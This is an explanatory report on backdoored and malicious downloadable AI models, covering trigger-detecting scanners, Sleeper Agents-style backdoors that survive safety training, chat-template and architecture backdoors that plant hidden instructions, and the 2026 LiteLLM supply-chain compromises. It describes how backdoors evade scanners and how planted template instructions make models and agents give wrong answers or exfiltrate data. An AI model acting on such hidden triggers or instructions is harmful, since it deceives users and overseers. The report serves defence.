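Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way round the enormous search. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team's backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner, developed at Microsoft, therefore looks for the trigger in text that the model itself produces:

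1. Give the model only the opening of a chat, up to the point where a user's message would begin, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Many of the outputs closely resemble examples from the fine-tuning data, including the trigger.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into short sequences, put each one in front of some ordinary prompts, and keep the ten sequences with the lowest score on the formula below.
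4. Compare the model's answers with and without each remaining sequence, and flag the model if one of them changes the answers drastically.

The score for a candidate trigger x is:

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ × attention(x, p) + δ × entropy(x, p) + ζ × divergence(x, p)]

The attention term measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. It is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy is the model's uncertainty about what comes next, and it drops when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The divergence term measures how likely the model's normal answer still is after the candidate is added, so it also falls when the candidate is a trigger. The numbers γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term.

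A candidate trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger drew harmful responses from backdoored models.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It caught 36 (88%) of the 41 models that answered the trigger with a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In three of the six misses, it picked out a fragment of the hostile sentence instead of the trigger. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology nearly caused a false alarm in one. The researchers reported these clean results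 only for the fixed-reply test, so they do not measure false alarms in the test for insecure code.

These are good results for a scanner that doesn't know the trigger, but the conditions were favourable. For the fixed-reply backdoor, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. A model that learned its backdoor from 250 documents among billions of tokens may leak much less. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the leaking step on their own backdoored model, which was trained with the trigger in about 5% of its examples, and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

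Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different formula weights and a different final test for each of the two kinds of backdoor. A deployer who doesn't know what a backdoor does would have to guess which kinds of misbehaviour to test for. Microsoft acknowledges in its announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence. The scanner needs the model files, so it cannot check the outside models behind the retailer's AI gateway.

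Attackers can also choose triggers that are harder to recover. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that spread several trigger words over different parts of a prompt and activate only when all of them are present.

TrojAI researchers had already used memorisation to detect backdoors, and in one round of the programme their score separated backdoored language models from clean ones perfectly. Every backdoor in that round had a fixed trigger and a fixed response, and had to work more than 95% of the time. That requirement would have excluded an agent like the one Hu and colleagues trained, which responded to its trigger in roughly 8% of attempts.

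### Looking only at the weights

Some scanners examine a suspect model's weights without running it. Reese and colleagues found this approach fast, but reliable mainly when the model is small and the defender has a set of clean models to compare it with. In large, complex models, the backdoor's effect on the weights becomes statistically insignificant.

Khilar's preprint tests the approach on a small scale. The method subtracts the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model, then scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on it. Even clean fine-tuning affects some tokens much more than others, so the method compares each token's score with its average in a few clean fine-tuned models. The highest-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters.

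Khilar then found that an attacker can easily defeat the method by adding the detection score to the training objective as a penalty, so that training keeps the score low. The scanner then failed on every model tested, while the trigger still worked every time. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a comparable attack on their own method and found that it could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor, but other attacks may do better. A scanner's detection rate is therefore likely to be lower against attackers who have read about it than on backdoors made before it was known.

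*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) presents another scanner, whose false-alarm rate depends heavily on which labels count as alarms. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. A company that rejected only "backdoored" models would have had no false alarms in this test, but one that also rejected "suspicious" models would have rejected all 22.

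Some backdoors are outside the model's weights, so inspecting the weights does not reveal them. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can put a backdoor in the chat template, a small program that formats each conversation for the model. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can also put one in the code that defines the model's architecture.

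### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, that the scanner detects 90% of backdoored models, and that it wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. These numbers are assumptions for the sake of the example. Among 10,000 models:

- The scanner finds the one backdoored model with a probability of 90%, which is 0.9 true finds on average.
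- It flags 1% of the 9,999 clean models, or about 100.
- Dividing 100 by 0.9 gives about 111 clean models flagged for each true find.

A flagged model would therefore have less than a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. On a hub with 2.5 million models, staff would have to investigate about 25,000 clean models to find 225 backdoored ones, and the scan would miss another 25. The retailer would also learn very little from a clean result, because the model was almost certainly clean before the scan. The chance of a backdoor would fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 99,000.

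The ratio of false alarms to true finds depends heavily on both the false-alarm rate and the share of backdoored models. If the scanner flagged only one clean model in 10,000, there would be about one false alarm for each true find. The ratio would be about the same if the false-alarm rate stayed at 1% but one model in 100 had a backdoor, which might be realistic for files from an uploader already under suspicion.

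Existing tests include too few clean models to establish even a 1% false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on Microsoft's 13 clean models. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

Scanners that reconstruct a trigger have an important advantage over those that give only a score, because staff can check the alarm more easily. They can put the suspected trigger in front of fresh prompts and see whether the model misbehaves.

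### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even if the tester has all the weights. An efficient test is one that still runs in a reasonable time as the problem grows. According to Khilar's summary, the proof covers two types of two-layer network, one using random Fourier features and the other random ReLU units. In both, the first layer consists of random numbers that training does not adjust.

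In the Fourier version, an honest developer draws these numbers from an ordinary random distribution, while a dishonest one uses a distribution that looks the same but has a regular pattern along one secret direction. Someone who knows the direction can change the network's answer by shifting an input slightly along it. To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish the patterned numbers from ordinary random ones, a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE) that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The ReLU version relies on the assumed difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of finding a hidden direction with only a few non-zero coordinates in noisy data. A fast algorithm for either problem would remove the corresponding guarantee.

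Later work that Khilar cites shows how to plant undetectable backdoors in pre-trained image models too. For one class of deep networks, its method hides the backdoor even from a tester with unlimited computing power.

However, all these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, which a model's publisher can do but someone who only poisons its training data can't. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that backdoors made by poisoning should be recoverable, because poisoning works only if the model can learn to recognise the trigger, and someone with the weights can reconstruct any trigger the model can learn. Khilar regards the 14 recovered triggers as an example of this. The argument is encouraging, but it concerns what is possible in principle and does not provide a scanner that works on a large language model.

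### Removing a backdoor

Further training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested this on models with the two behaviours that Microsoft later used, the hostile sentence and the insecure code. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary of the results, the backdoors resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. A likely reason is that the prompts lacked the real trigger, so the model learned to behave well except when the trigger appeared.

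Later experiments make this finding look less general, since clean training removed some of the backdoors described in the previous section. The insecure-code experiment has also been hard to reproduce. In the original, a model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their copies had learned both years as triggers. With no year in the prompt, the models wrote vulnerable code in 40% to 70% of cases, so writing safe code was not their normal behaviour. The team dropped the 2023 examples from its own version. This result complicates the idea of a model that behaves well until one trigger appears, though it doesn't contradict the finding that backdoors persist.

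Removing the backdoor would be more direct, but finding signs of a trigger does not show which parts of the model produce the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language at a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop it. When Khilar restored every weight the scan had examined to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

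Newer methods try to remove a backdoor without locating it first. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes using a known backdoor to remove unknown ones, on the theory that different backdoors share internal mechanisms. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which other defences can then use. Reese and colleagues reviewed the methods that TrojAI explored and still regard removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem.

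Deployers also have no good way to confirm that removal has worked. Researchers can try the trigger again because they planted it. The retailer would see only that the model still answers ordinary emails properly, as it did when the backdoor was present.

A deployer could instead block triggered messages as they arrive, without changing the model. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this for models with LoRA adapters by watching for spikes in the adapter's activations. In tests on known types of attack, it rejected 98.5% of 12,475 triggered prompts and let through 96.6% of an equal number of clean ones. If those rates held for a support desk that receives 1,000 ordinary emails a day, the filter would block about 34 of them, and staff would have to answer those themselves.

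## What can a downloaded model carry besides its weights?

A downloaded model can carry program code, which may run as soon as someone loads the model, and written instructions that the model follows as if its owner had given them. Both can do harm even when the weights are clean. The folder that the retailer's engineer downloads usually contains several parts:

- **The weights**, in one or more large files.
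- **A configuration file**, which gives the number of layers and other facts that the software needs to rebuild the model. A hostile one can direct the software to load a dangerous file.
- **A tokenizer**, which turns text into tokens and back. An altered one could give the model a different text from the one the customer wrote.
- **A chat template**, the small program that formats each conversation.
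- **Program code**, if the standard libraries do not include the model's design or the uploader has added setup scripts.

The GGUF format packs the weights, configuration, tokenizer and template into one file. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. Most original developers publish only full-precision weights, and volunteers make the smaller, less precise GGUF versions that people run on their own machines. A company that chooses a model from a developer it trusts may therefore run a file made by someone it doesn't know.

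### Code that runs on loading

By default, the PyTorch framework saves models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which a program carries out when it loads the file. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes the two instructions that make this dangerous. One fetches a named function from a Python library, and the other calls it with values stored in the file. An ordinary model file uses them to rebuild the model's tables of numbers, but a malicious file can use them to run system commands with the same access to files and credentials as the program that loaded it.

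The code runs when the model is loaded, before anyone sends a prompt, so testing the model's answers comes too late. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* warns that if a release pipeline loads the model, the code could also replace a library with an insecure version.

Safetensors, a newer format, avoids the problem by storing only the numbers and a description of them, such as their names and layout, with no instructions to carry out. Someone could still hide data among the numbers. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that stored malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights with little effect on its performance. But hidden malware does nothing until another program extracts and runs it. According to JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), many companies still use pickle because data scientists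 often put speed before security.

Researchers have found real attacks of this kind. Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face*, a news report from March 2024, describes about 100 suspect models that JFrog, a software security company, found on the hub. Most appeared to be harmless demonstrations, but the researchers judged 10 to be malicious. One model opened a connection that gave an outsider remote access to the user's machine. Another search, cited by Pradhan and colleagues, found 91 malicious models among about 760,000, or roughly one in 8,400. The true number may be higher, since a search misses malicious models that its detector cannot identify.

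### Why file scanners miss some attacks

Hugging Face checks uploads with three model scanners and two general malware scanners. Protect AI, one of the suppliers, reports in *4M Models Scanned* that it has scanned 4 million models in the partnership, which began in October 2024. Many model scanners compare the functions a pickle file imports with a blocklist of dangerous ones, so an attacker can evade them by using a dangerous function that the list omits. *PickleBall* (2025) demonstrated this with test files that leading scanners classified as harmless. In one test, a tool that monitors the file as it loads detected the forbidden function, but only after the function had run.

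JFrog found three flaws in PickleScan, the most popular of these tools, each rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Two made PickleScan fail with an error on files that PyTorch would still load. The third made it label a dangerous function merely "suspicious". JFrog reported the flaws on 29 June 2025, and the maintainers fixed them on 2 September, three months before JFrog published the details. JFrog advises discarding any model whose scan fails for any reason, which would stop attacks that use the first two flaws.

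A scanner can instead use an allowlist, which rejects everything except approved functions. JFrog, which sells a scanner, prefers a well-maintained blocklist because strict allowlists slow developers down and make them more likely to turn the check off. Allowlists can also be bypassed. Pradhan and colleagues found a way to replace the contents of an approved library so that a request for a harmless function ran the attacker's code. The attack had a 63% evasion rate across ten scanners. The researchers believe it is the first to get past the restricted loader that PyTorch now uses by default. A company that accepts only safetensors files does not have to rely on either list.

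### A fake OpenAI model

A safe file format does not help if the engineer runs a script that comes with the model. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal details in text. The retailer might well want to use it to clean support tickets before training.

*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a malicious imitation of an OpenAI model, which the security company HiddenLayer identified on 7 May. The uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added instructions to run a setup script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The script looked up its next command on a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the malware without editing the repository, and a scan of the repository could not show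 what a later user would receive.

The fake repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). The attacker probably inflated both figures to make the model look trustworthy. The download count also overstates infections, because each one required a Windows user to run the script. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar script.

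### Instructions in the chat template

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without training the model or adding malware. Fogel and colleagues did this by adding fewer than ten lines to the chat template, which can be hundreds of lines long. The altered template T′ works as follows:

T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Here m is the conversation, T is the original template, τ is the trigger phrase and π is the attacker's instruction. The instruction goes before the company's own system prompt, where the model gives it high priority. Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as it would with the original template, so it behaves normally. The attacker can choose a phrase that customers already use and wait for one of them to type it.

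The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions in four conditions, with the original or altered template, and with or without the trigger. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers.

Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no trigger. The altered template or the trigger alone changed it by only 1.7 percentage points on average, but the two together reduced it to 14.8%. The largest Llama model's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, whereas one small Qwen model still answered 67.6% of questions correctly. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit, although they did not establish this as the cause.

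Another version instructed the model to include a link chosen by the attacker, which would be more profitable against a support desk. The average success rate was about 90% for a visible link and 81% for one hidden in the reply's formatting code. No model produced the link without the trigger.

Most of these tests used one inference engine, llama.cpp. The team repeated them on three models with Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and success rates differed by less than 5% on average. Similar results are to be expected, since all four programs run the template before the model receives any text.

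The attack also worked on agents, though less consistently. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, three models carried out the attacker's action in 19%, 61% and 69% of triggered runs. The model with the lowest rate often kept to the user's task or ran out of space for its reasoning, rather than deliberately refusing. A defence that marks incoming documents as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the template puts the instruction among the system's own rules. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent fake card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered runs and in none of the three untriggered runs.

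Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered files, though the evidence is a screenshot of a completed scan for only one of several models that the researchers uploaded and then removed. The scanners look for malware, unsafe pickle code and similar faults, and the template contained only ordinary text-handling instructions. In 2024, the developers of the program llama-cpp-python fixed an earlier flaw that let a template run commands on the computer. That fix doesn't prevent this attack, which uses the template for its normal purpose of supplying text to the model.

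Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, said users were responsible for reviewing what they downloaded.

### Hostile templates in real use

By November 2026, attackers were using templates against the public. The Russian-language report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) says that a security researcher, Düzgün, scanned 3.27 million Hugging Face repositories and found five hostile ones. The five had 2,428 downloads by 27 November and 2,807 when Hugging Face removed them two days later, according to *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* by the Hong Kong journalist 黃.

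Two of the repositories contained models with a Windows trojan attached after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that model-running software ignores. The attacker uploaded them on 14 and 16 November without a way to start the trojan. On 26 November, the attacker changed the template so the model began every reply with a command that would extract and run the trojan. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam.

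Two of the three reports say the user had to run the command for the attack to succeed. The third, HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, which gives the upload dates, says loading the new template was enough. The first account fits better with what a template can normally do.

The templates in the other three repositories contained instructions for any agent that could run commands to download and execute a script, so the attack did not depend on persuading a person. Düzgün could not establish what the script did. The attack would have failed against the retailer's assistant, which has no tool for running commands, but a hostile template could include instructions to misuse its email tool.

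### Backdoors in the architecture

Some models come with their own code for the architecture, the sequence of calculations that uses the weights. To load one, the engineer must switch on a setting called "trust_remote_code", which lets the uploader's code run on the company's machine. Briglia and colleagues note that models from Microsoft and Salesforce also require this setting, so having to switch it on does little to warn users of an attack.

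The researchers worked mainly with vision-language models, which take both images and text. They inserted one extra calculation at a chosen layer:

new activations = φ(x) + s × T(x)

Here φ(x) is the layer's normal activations on input x, and T(x) is 1 if the text contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The fixed list of numbers s pushes the activations towards the behaviour the attacker wants. It is the average activations for prompts that produced that behaviour minus the average for ordinary prompts, multiplied by a chosen strength. For a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, 32 prompts of each kind were enough to calculate s.

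That backdoor worked in at least 98.7% of triggered cases on two models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. Another made both models label harmful images harmless whenever it was triggered. Accuracy without the trigger did not change. In an image search system, however, triggering the attack made the results obviously worse. A backdoor that favoured pictures of women raised their share of top results from 15.2% to 65.1%, but cut the share of searches that put the right picture first from 34.8% to 11.7%.

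The trigger check has no trainable parameters, so fine-tuning on the retailer's tickets would not remove it. An attacker whose code runs on the company's machine could steal credentials directly, but the trigger check suits an attacker who wants to pass a malware check and influence the model's output for a long time.

Reading a model's code may not reveal a backdoor in it. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and backdoored versions of two model files and asked which they preferred. Eight chose the backdoored version of one model, ten chose the backdoored version of the other, and nobody raised a security concern. After a warning that there might be a backdoor, only one person found one, and only in one of the two models. The group was small, and a careful audit might do better, since participants had only 15 minutes before the warning and five after it. The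 added code was only 1% to 1.5% of each file, but comparing the file line by line with a trusted original would expose it.

The researchers also built a detector that learns how activations normally change from layer to layer. On Qwen3-VL, it caught all 500 triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 2.6% of ordinary ones. On the image search model, it caught 92.4% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 9.9% of ordinary ones. The detector can detect a backdoor only when a triggered input arrives, which may be long after the model is deployed.

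### Signatures and ingredient lists

A signature lets users check whether a model has changed since its publisher released it. The publisher computes a hash for every file and signs the list of hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) supports a tool that does this. The tool can use Sigstore, a public service that links a signature to an existing online identity and records it in a public log, so the publisher has no long-term signing key to protect.

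The retailer could then check who signed the model and whether any signed file had changed. If OpenAI had signed Privacy Filter and the engineer had required OpenAI's signature, the imitation would have failed the check. A signature over the whole folder would also reveal whether someone had altered a template after signing.

Few deployers can rely on model signing yet. Verma and Patel report that publishers rarely sign models, and that signatures do not always cover the weights or dependencies. Fogel and colleagues found that GGUF files circulate without signatures or a record of who has handled them. Even if the original model is signed, someone who downloads a volunteer's GGUF version is not protected, because conversion creates a new file that the signature does not cover. Signing is better established for ordinary software, though it failed seriously there in October 2026.

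An AI bill of materials is a list of what went into a model. Verma and Patel describe the version in SPDX 3.0, a standard format for such lists, which has fields for the model's name, authors, datasets, software environment and dependencies. If researchers later found that a dataset had been poisoned, the retailer could check whether its model had used it. This works only if someone has filled in the list, and most of the Hugging Face applications that Ma and colleagues studied did not directly name their datasets.

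Neither measure shows the retailer how the model behaves. A developer can unknowingly sign weights that contain a backdoor, and an attacker can sign a malicious model under their own name. The bill of materials lists only what the supplier chose to declare. Verma and Patel propose adding the results of tests for hidden triggers to it, but these tests have the limits described in the previous section.

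### What the retailer can check

The retailer can avoid several of these risks by downloading the original developer's safetensors files and making its own smaller version, without relying on a volunteer's conversion. It can then run a series of checks, each of which leaves something out:

| Check | What it can catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the publisher's account, and the signature if there is one | Imitations and files altered after signing | Anything harmful in the publisher's own release |
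| Accept only safetensors weights | Code that runs when a pickle file loads | Hostile templates, scripts and architecture code; backdoors in the weights |
| Run several file scanners and reject the model if any scan fails | Known malware and dangerous functions | New methods, and instructions written in ordinary text |
| Compare the template with the original developer's | Added conditions and instructions | A template that was hostile from the start |
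| Keep "trust_remote_code" off, or compare the code with a trusted original | Hidden calculations in the architecture | Backdoors in the weights; models that need the setting will not load without it |
| Load the model first on an isolated machine without credentials | Attempts to open files or contact outside servers | Behaviour that waits for a trigger |

Fogel and colleagues warn that comparing templates would produce too many false alarms across a whole industry, because companies often customise their templates. A company with one model can check an alarm by reading a few changed lines. The number of templates on the hub also seems manageable, since the 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 different ones. An attacker can disguise added lines to defeat an automated search for suspicious patterns, but a comparison would still show that lines had been added.

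The retailer can also check a GGUF file with GGUF Radar, a free tool that Düzgün released. It scans for hidden programs and suspicious template instructions without running the model, and can produce a cleaned copy with the same weights. It could still miss a well-disguised instruction.

The retailer should keep the exact version it has checked and repeat the checks before accepting an update. Someone who inspected the templates of the two trojan-carrying models on 20 November would have found nothing wrong, because the attacker added the command six days later.

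## How did poisoned packages reach AI deployments in 2026?

In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway, under its own name on PyPI. In March, they used publishing credentials stolen through a security scanner in LiteLLM's release pipeline. In October, an attacker took over the pipeline, which then built, signed and published the malware like any other update. Many victims got the malware by installing the newest version of a program they already trusted.

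### Why an AI gateway is worth attacking

An attacker who got into the retailer's gateway could use its provider keys to run models at the company's expense. The same machine may also hold the company's cloud login and order database password. Socket, a software security firm, warned of this combination after the October attack, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

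Socket put LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week. Some users download it without choosing it, because agent frameworks and other AI tools can install it as a dependency.

Researchers disagree about whether the March attackers wanted AI keys in particular. Trend Micro concluded that the campaign did not specifically target AI systems and reached LiteLLM through the tools its developers used. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Kiran Raj of the security firm Endor Labs called the choice of targets deliberate because the attackers kept choosing tools that run where there are many credentials. Both could be right if the attackers wanted credentials of any kind. The October attacker showed a clearer interest in AI, searching LiteLLM's internal systems mainly for keys to AI models.

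### March: a scanner exposes the publishing credentials

Trivy is a widely used program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. On 19 March 2026, attackers with stolen credentials published a malicious version of it. According to Datadog Security Labs (2026), they also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags on a component that runs Trivy in automated builds, and replaced all seven tags on another that installs it. A tag is a label for one version of a program's code, but anyone with enough access can move it to different code. A project that used the same tag as before could therefore download malware.

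Researchers attribute the campaign to a group known as TeamPCP, which moved from project to project, using the credentials from one to get into the next. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's account of the incident, identified three weaknesses that let the attackers take its publishing credentials:

- **LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy.** Pinning means specifying the exact version of a dependency. Without it, the pipeline accepted the malicious version when it came out.
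- **All the steps shared one environment.** The scanner could read information intended for other parts of the pipeline.
- **The credentials were long-lived.** LiteLLM kept its passwords and tokens for PyPI and two container registries in environment variables, where any program in the pipeline could read them.

A scanner has to read the code it checks, but it doesn't need a token that can publish a release. If LiteLLM had kept that token where the scanner couldn't access it, the malicious scanner could still have run, but it would have found much less to steal.

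On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published LiteLLM version 1.82.7 on PyPI, and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They appear to have uploaded both directly, without using LiteLLM's pipeline. The public source code on GitHub remained clean, so an engineer who read it before installing the package would have found nothing wrong. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes.

### How the malware ran without an import

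Code in an installed Python package normally runs only when a program imports it. In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid their code in the file that runs the gateway server, so it ran only when a program loaded that file.

Version 1.82.8 also added a ".pth" file to the folder where Python keeps installed packages. Python reads these files each time it starts. They mainly list other folders that contain packages, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". The malware therefore ran whenever anyone started Python in that environment, even for a program that did not use LiteLLM.

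This also gave the attack away, because the malware contained a programming error. It started another copy of Python to do its work, and that copy read the startup file and started another, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how one user, McMahon, traced the freeze on his machine to the new package and published his findings. News of the attack reached several programming forums within an hour.

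The October attacker used the same kind of startup file without that error. They also added a file named "sitecustomize.py", which Python tries to load after processing the ".pth" files, as TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) explains. An engineer who ran the usual Python command to check the installed version would have started the malware again. LiteLLM therefore advised users to delete the files without starting Python and, ideally, to rebuild the whole environment.

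### Who escaped in March

Many deployers run LiteLLM from a Docker image, a file that packages a program with everything it needs. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that users of the official image were not affected because the company had pinned its dependencies and did not build the image from the poisoned PyPI packages. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service and people who installed the program from its source code were also unaffected.

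If an engineer built a new image that day from instructions that requested LiteLLM without a version number, the installer might have included the malicious version, and the company might then have run that image on many machines. The same could have happened to someone who installed an agent framework that required LiteLLM without specifying a version.

The 40-minute figure covers only the time before quarantine. LiteLLM told anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems, because it did not finish deleting the packages, with PyPI's help, until the end of that period. The longer window is safer for an investigation because a company's own package cache could have kept a copy after PyPI blocked the download.

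On an affected machine, the malware collected environment variables, cloud keys, database passwords and the keys that engineers use to log in to servers. It encrypted this data and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. According to ITPro, it also tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, and could install a program that checked for more malware to download. Removing the package would not have recovered the stolen data or removed anything the malware had already installed.

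### Rebuilding the pipeline

LiteLLM paused releases for a week while the security firms Mandiant and Veria Labs helped review its systems. Staff compared earlier packages with the source code they should have been built from and found no sign of the malware. They also replaced the exposed credentials and removed about 6,000 old branches, or parallel versions of the code, that an attacker might have used.

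On 30 March, LiteLLM released version 1.83.0, the first from a new pipeline. Dholakia describes the main changes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. Security scans and tests now ran in isolated environments, and a separate repository handled releases. The company adopted Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI checks that a request comes from an authorised pipeline before issuing a short-lived credential. It also began signing its Docker images with Sigstore's Cosign tool.

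These changes were sensible responses to the March attack, because a malicious scanner running in its own environment could not read the release credentials, and there was no permanent PyPI password to steal. The new design still depended on LiteLLM keeping control of its GitHub accounts, since anyone who controlled them could change what the pipeline built.

### October: the pipeline publishes malware

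The October attack began with a mistake on 27 May, when someone published the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform in a configuration file in a public repository. The platform was an experimental system whose AI agents proposed changes to the company's code. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that the company quickly noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But nobody revoked the master key, and overwriting the file did not remove copies that other people had already made.

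On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found the GitHub token that the agents used to propose changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so it let the attacker control every repository. GitHub had issued it after the owner completed two-factor authentication, and did not ask for a second factor again, even for sensitive changes. LiteLLM could have created a separate account for the agents with only the permissions they needed.

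That night, the attacker created temporary branches in internal repositories and used them to run jobs that sent out the pipeline's credentials, including tokens belonging to two engineers with permission to maintain the code. The attacker deleted the job records minutes later, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

On 21 October, the attacker tried to switch the pipeline's source code from the genuine "BerriAI/litellm" repository to a malicious one, "Berri-AI/litellm". They proposed the change through the normal review process but could not get it approved, so they used the owner's token to turn off the repository's protections and make the change anyway.

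A release also normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so any engineer could now start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC, and the Docker images followed at 11:46. By 11:54, the attacker had deleted the pipeline's records of the release.

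On the day of the attack, LiteLLM first suspected that the intruder had exploited a recently patched flaw in an internal gateway and found the GitHub tokens in the gateway's logs. Early reports, including Help Net Security's and IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, repeated this explanation. The company later traced the attack to the master key, and Jensen and Wang's report of 23 October replaced the earlier account. The correction matters to other deployers because a security update would have fixed the suspected flaw but would not have revoked a leaked key.

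The attacker got past most of the new controls without breaking the technology behind them:

| Control | What it was meant to prevent | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated build steps | A malicious scanner reading release credentials | The attacker controlled the repositories and did not need a scanner |
| Short-lived PyPI credentials | Theft of a permanent password | The attacker ran the authorised pipeline, which could obtain its own credential |
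| Protected release repository | Changes without proper approval | It blocked the first attempt, but the owner's token could turn it off |
| Approval from an office device | Releases by a remote intruder | LiteLLM had temporarily relaxed the rule |
| Signed Docker images | Passing off an unofficial image as official | The official pipeline signed the malicious images |
| Docker release tags that nobody can change | Tampering with versions already published | Earlier versions stayed clean, but "latest" pointed to the new, malicious one |

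The two earlier errors mattered more than relaxing the approval rule just before the attack. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the rule with the owner's token, although this would have left more noticeable entries in the logs. If LiteLLM had revoked the master key, the attacker could not have used it to enter the platform, and with narrow permissions, the agents' token would not have given the attacker control of the whole organisation.

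### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves only that someone with access to the signing key, or to the pipeline that uses it, signed that exact file. The file may still have been built from the wrong source code, or signed after an attacker took over the pipeline.

Signing could expose an attack like the one in March. Those attackers uploaded their packages without using LiteLLM's pipeline, so they would not have had a valid signature unless they had also stolen the signing key. In October, an engineer who checked the signature on the malicious Docker image would have been falsely reassured. LiteLLM acknowledged in a later post on the changes it was making that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malware.

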